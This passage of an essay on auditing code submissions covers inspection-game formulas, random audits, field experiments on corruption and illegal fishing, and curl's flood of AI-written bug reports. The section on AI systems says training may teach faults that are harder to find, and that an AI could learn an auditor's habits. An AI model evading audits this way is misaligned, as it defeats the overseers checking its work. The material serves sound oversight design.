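| B | $300 | $200 | 4 |
| A | $5,000 | $950 | 1.9 |

C now comes first because blocking it would lose a valuable change that is probably sound. A comes last because the check would still miss 40% of its very damaging defects. Many organizations need both rankings. At Meta, a diff that RADAR doesn't approve normally waits for human review, so the second ranking suits that queue, while the first suits diffs that have already landed and are due for later review.

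## Random audits and limits on submissions

Proposers who know how an overseer chooses what to check can avoid a check. Suppose reviewers read every change of more than 400 lines and accept shorter ones that pass the tests. An author with a 1,200-line change can split it into four changes of 300 lines, and nobody will read any of them. If the rule depends on the type of edit, the author can describe a new feature as a cleanup. An author in a hurry may do this without bad intentions, after noticing which changes get through quickly.

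Public purchasing in Chile gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. Government bodies there buy goods either through auctions open to any qualified firm or directly from a supplier they choose. The government wanted more auctions, but the national auditor's checklist had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023), in *Distortion by Audit*, compared bodies just above and just below the cutoff scores at which an audit became more likely. The share of purchases made by auction was later 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower at bodies just above the cutoffs, which used more direct contracts instead. They justified over half of the extra direct contracts as emergencies.

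The officials who avoided auctions may have had nothing to hide. An auction has more steps than a direct contract, so there are more chances for mistakes. Auditors found twice as many infractions in auctions as in comparable direct contracts. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking a random selection of the steps in an auction, so that both methods get equal scrutiny, and looking harder at the reasons officials give for avoiding auctions.

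An overseer can audit some changes at random. If every change has a 20% chance of an audit, splitting one change into four raises the chance that somebody reads at least part of it from 20% to 59%. The auditor should then read the other parts, because some faults are visible only when the parts are read together.

### How often to audit

Economists analyze this problem with *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who can gain by breaking a rule. Let

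- *q* be the chance that the overseer audits a submission,
- *d* the chance that an audit of a bad submission finds the fault,
- *g* the proposer's gain from a bad submission that goes undetected,
- *P* the penalty if the overseer detects it.

All gains are relative to submitting good work. The overseer detects a bad submission with probability *qd*, so the proposer's expected gain from it is (1 − *qd*)*g* − *qdP*. This is zero or less, and the proposer has no reason to try, when

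*q* ≥ *g* / [*d*(*g* + *P*)].

With *g* = 1, *P* = 9 and *d* = 0.5, the overseer must audit one submission in five. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same expression for the inspection rate at which neither side gains by changing its behavior.

| Penalty *P* | Detection chance *d* | Audit rate needed when *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 20% |
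| 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 200%, which is impossible |
| 9 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.05 | 200%, which is impossible |

When the penalty is small or faults are hard to find, even auditing every submission may not deter a bad one. Audits can deter it only if *dP* is at least (1 − *d*)*g*, meaning that a proposer who is certain to be audited expects to lose at least as much as they gain.

If reviewers have 600 minutes a day to check 100 changes, they can do about 13 audits of 45 minutes each, not 20. To deter bad submissions at that rate, either the penalty would have to rise from 9 to 14, or the chance that an audit detects a bad submission would have to rise from 50% to 75%.

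The gain can come from fraud or from the time a proposer saves by not testing the code. The formula applies only to faults that the proposer could have avoided, because no penalty deters a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented. Auditing a fifth of submissions with a 50% chance of detection finds only one in ten of these mistakes.

Auditors make mistakes, which makes very large penalties less attractive than they appear in the first row of the table. If auditors wrongly find fault with 5% of the sound submissions they audit, an honest proposer loses an average of 0.09 per submission when the audit rate is 20% and the penalty is 9, and 0.099 when the rate is 2% and the penalty is 99. Rarer audits with larger penalties save the overseer's time, but they don't reduce honest proposers' average loss, and they concentrate it on fewer of them. Some people will stop submitting rather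 than risk a large penalty.

### Keeping the audits going

Audits that work find almost nothing, so the overseer will be tempted to spend the time on something else. If it does, bad submissions become worthwhile again. Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite an argument by the political scientist George Tsebelis that, for this reason, a harsher penalty may lead to less enforcement instead of less crime. The overseer can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it even when the audits find nothing.

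A fixed quota of audits causes a different problem, because proposers can track how many audits remain. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyzes an inspector who must spread a few inspections over more periods while the other side watches. Suppose an overseer has one audit to use in five days, an audit always finds the fault, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from escaping detection. By von Stengel's formula, the overseer should audit on the first day with probability 1/6. If the audit remains unused, the probability rises to 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3 on the next three days, and the overseer always uses it on the last day.

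If the overseer commits to this schedule, the proposer's best plan is to behave until the audit has happened and then submit the bad change. This works two times in three, because the audit falls on the last day only a third of the time. The overseer can remove this safe period by deciding at random, separately for each change, whether to audit it, with no quota. The number of audits will then vary from day to day, so the overseer needs some spare capacity.

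### Auditing the claims that pay

Robert Townsend's theory of *costly state verification* helps an overseer decide which submissions to audit at random. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts in which one party knows how much it has earned and the other can find out only through a costly check, as when an investor puts money into a firm whose profits only its managers can see. If the checks can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum without a check, and the investor checks only when the firm reports that it earned too little to pay.

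Townsend then shows that random checks can do better. Suppose the firm has either 100 or 20, and owes the investor 60 in a good year and 20 in a bad one. After a good year, an honest firm keeps 40, and a firm that falsely reports a bad year keeps 80 if it isn't checked. If the firm loses everything when a check exposes the lie, the investor needs to check only a random half of the bad-year reports, because lying then leaves the firm with 40 on average, the same as honesty. The audit formula gives the same answer with *g* and *P* both 40 and *d* equal to 1.

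The investor never has to check a report of a good year, since no firm gains by falsely claiming one. Similarly, few authors would gain by describing a routine change as dangerous. Random audits are therefore most useful among changes that get little scrutiny because they seem routine, such as those that Meta's RADAR accepts without a human reviewer. These audits also show how often such changes are defective, which an overseer can't learn by checking only changes with high risk scores.

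### Penalties for an AI system

The formula assumes that the proposer weighs the penalty against the gain. A company that sells AI-written code can lose a contract, and a developer who runs an AI agent can lose the right to submit. Audits can deter both the company and the developer, who may then supervise the AI system more carefully.

The AI system has no money to lose, so if the overseer's only response to a bad change is to reject it, *P* is zero for the system. A penalty matters only if it changes what the system does. The system might know about a consequence, such as losing access to a tool, and act to avoid it. Or its developers might use audit results in training so that it produces fewer bad changes. Such training discourages only the faults that auditors find, and may teach the system to produce faults that are harder to find.

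The overseer can test whether random audits deter bad changes by raising the audit rate for a random half of an AI system's tasks, telling the system which tasks those are, and then checking equally large samples from both halves. If the share of bad changes is the same in both samples, the audits aren't deterring anything and are useful only for the faults they find.

### Village roads and illegal fish

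*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports the best-known field experiment on audits, which took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned that their project was certain to be audited, after they had received the award but before building began. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages, to estimate what each road had really cost.

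In villages not promised an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were. This difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but when related work such as drains and retaining walls is included, the difference is slightly larger and meets it. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visits, since the effect was about the same whether the auditors came during construction or only after it.

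Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain, probably because *d* and *P* in the formula were low. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but this was mostly faulty paperwork rather than proof of theft, and prosecutions were rare. The main penalty was public embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at a village meeting. Olken estimates that the missing share fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years.

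Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors didn't examine who got jobs on the project, and in audited villages relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. The experiment compared a 4% chance of an audit with a near-certain audit, so it can't show whether a 20% chance, for example, would have been enough.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial in Chile that tested how to schedule inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake each September, while the fish breed. Inspectors visited 83 groups of market vendors, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and visited some groups more often than others. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Researchers posing as shoppers then tried to buy hake.

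The inspections reduced illegal sales without ending them. Predictable visits became less effective over time, as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits also worked less well than infrequent ones. Vendors who saw more inspections learned sooner what the inspectors overlooked. They hid the hake in coolers, or put fresh hake on ice and said they had frozen it before the ban.

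So the detection chance can fall each time a proposer observes an audit. If *d* drops from 0.5 to 0.25 in the earlier example, the audit rate needed for deterrence doubles to 40%. An AI system that submits thousands of changes and sees the result of each audit could learn an auditor's habits much faster than a fish vendor could, so an overseer should vary both what auditors look for and when they look.

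### Limiting what comes in

Audits work badly on strangers because they have little to lose. Open-source projects accept changes and bug reports from anyone with an account, and AI has made both very easy to produce. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, they received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, and 20 since the start of the year. They ended the rewards that month.

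Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had already tried gentler methods. According to LWN, asking reporters on a form whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, which made *P* close to zero. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough. Ending the rewards reduced *g* instead. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the rewards for encouraging people to invent problems.

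Other projects limit who can submit. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from early 2026, notes that OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had over 2,500 open pull requests. The Pi coding agent project automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust, and the maintainers sometimes temporarily stop taking contributions from everyone.

A project could also require a deposit with each submission. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and an AI system can write one for almost nothing. A report with a 1% chance of being valid is worth sending, since it earns $10 on average. If the sender must pay a $20 deposit and gets it back only for a valid report, the same report loses about $10 on average. A careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time still expects to make $490 per report. Unlike a ban, the deposit works on new accounts, because the project has the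 money before anyone reads the report. But some honest people can't pay, and others won't trust the maintainers to judge fairly.

Daily caps, like those RADAR places on each source of automated changes, force a proposer with many candidates to choose among them. This improves the average submission if the proposer can tell which candidates are good. A cap on each account also rarely constrains honest beginners, since few of them have more than one change to offer at a time. As before, one person can get around the cap by opening many accounts.

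Requiring evidence moves some of the verification work back to the proposer, as proof-carrying code does. The evidence helps most when a machine can check it. For example, a project might accept a bug report only if it includes a short program that makes the software crash, and run that program before anyone reads the report. A written explanation is a weaker filter, because AI can produce a convincing one for a bug that doesn't exist.

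### Making the submitter responsible

Many projects now hold a person responsible for AI-written work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found policies on AI in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects also expect the contributor to understand the code and maintain it afterward. Another study cited in the paper found more disclosure and fuller review discussions in projects with explicit policies, though these projects may have been more careful before adopting them.

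Legal liability would go further by making the submitter pay for the damage a bad change causes. It could deter faults that no audit would find, as long as someone can later trace the damage to the change. It suits companies that sell software under contract, which have assets to lose and can buy insurance, much better than it suits volunteers. Someone who fixes a bug for free has little reason to risk a $100,000 claim, and someone who conceals their identity with a new account would probably never pay.

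### The cost to newcomers

The main objection to all these limits is that they shut out honest people whom the project doesn't know yet. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred useful AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Ending the rewards also ended payment for reports like these.

Rahman and colleagues cite research in which occasional contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote under 2% of the changes. A project that turned them away would therefore lose little code at first. But most long-term contributors start with a first change, and in another study they cite, about 30% of people whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them.

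The rise in AI-written pull requests may already be hurting newcomers. Across 294 projects, maintainers merged a share of one-time contributors' pull requests that was about 18% lower than researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Newcomers' submissions may have become worse, or maintainers may have become warier of strangers, and the figure doesn't show which. In Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 people who review code, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Respondents didn't reject AI-written work outright, and with newcomers they cared more about how the person took part in the review than about the person's reputation.

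A project can treat newcomers differently without excluding them. An established contributor risks losing a reputation that took years to build, so *P* is high and occasional audits may be enough. With *g* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, a penalty of 19 requires auditing 10% of their changes. For a newcomer with a penalty of 1.5, the rate is 80%. The project could review nearly all of a newcomer's changes, allow only one open pull request at a time to keep the work manageable, and relax both rules as the person builds a record. The audit rate for trusted contributors should never fall to zero, since a trusted account would then be the easiest way to get a bad change accepted.
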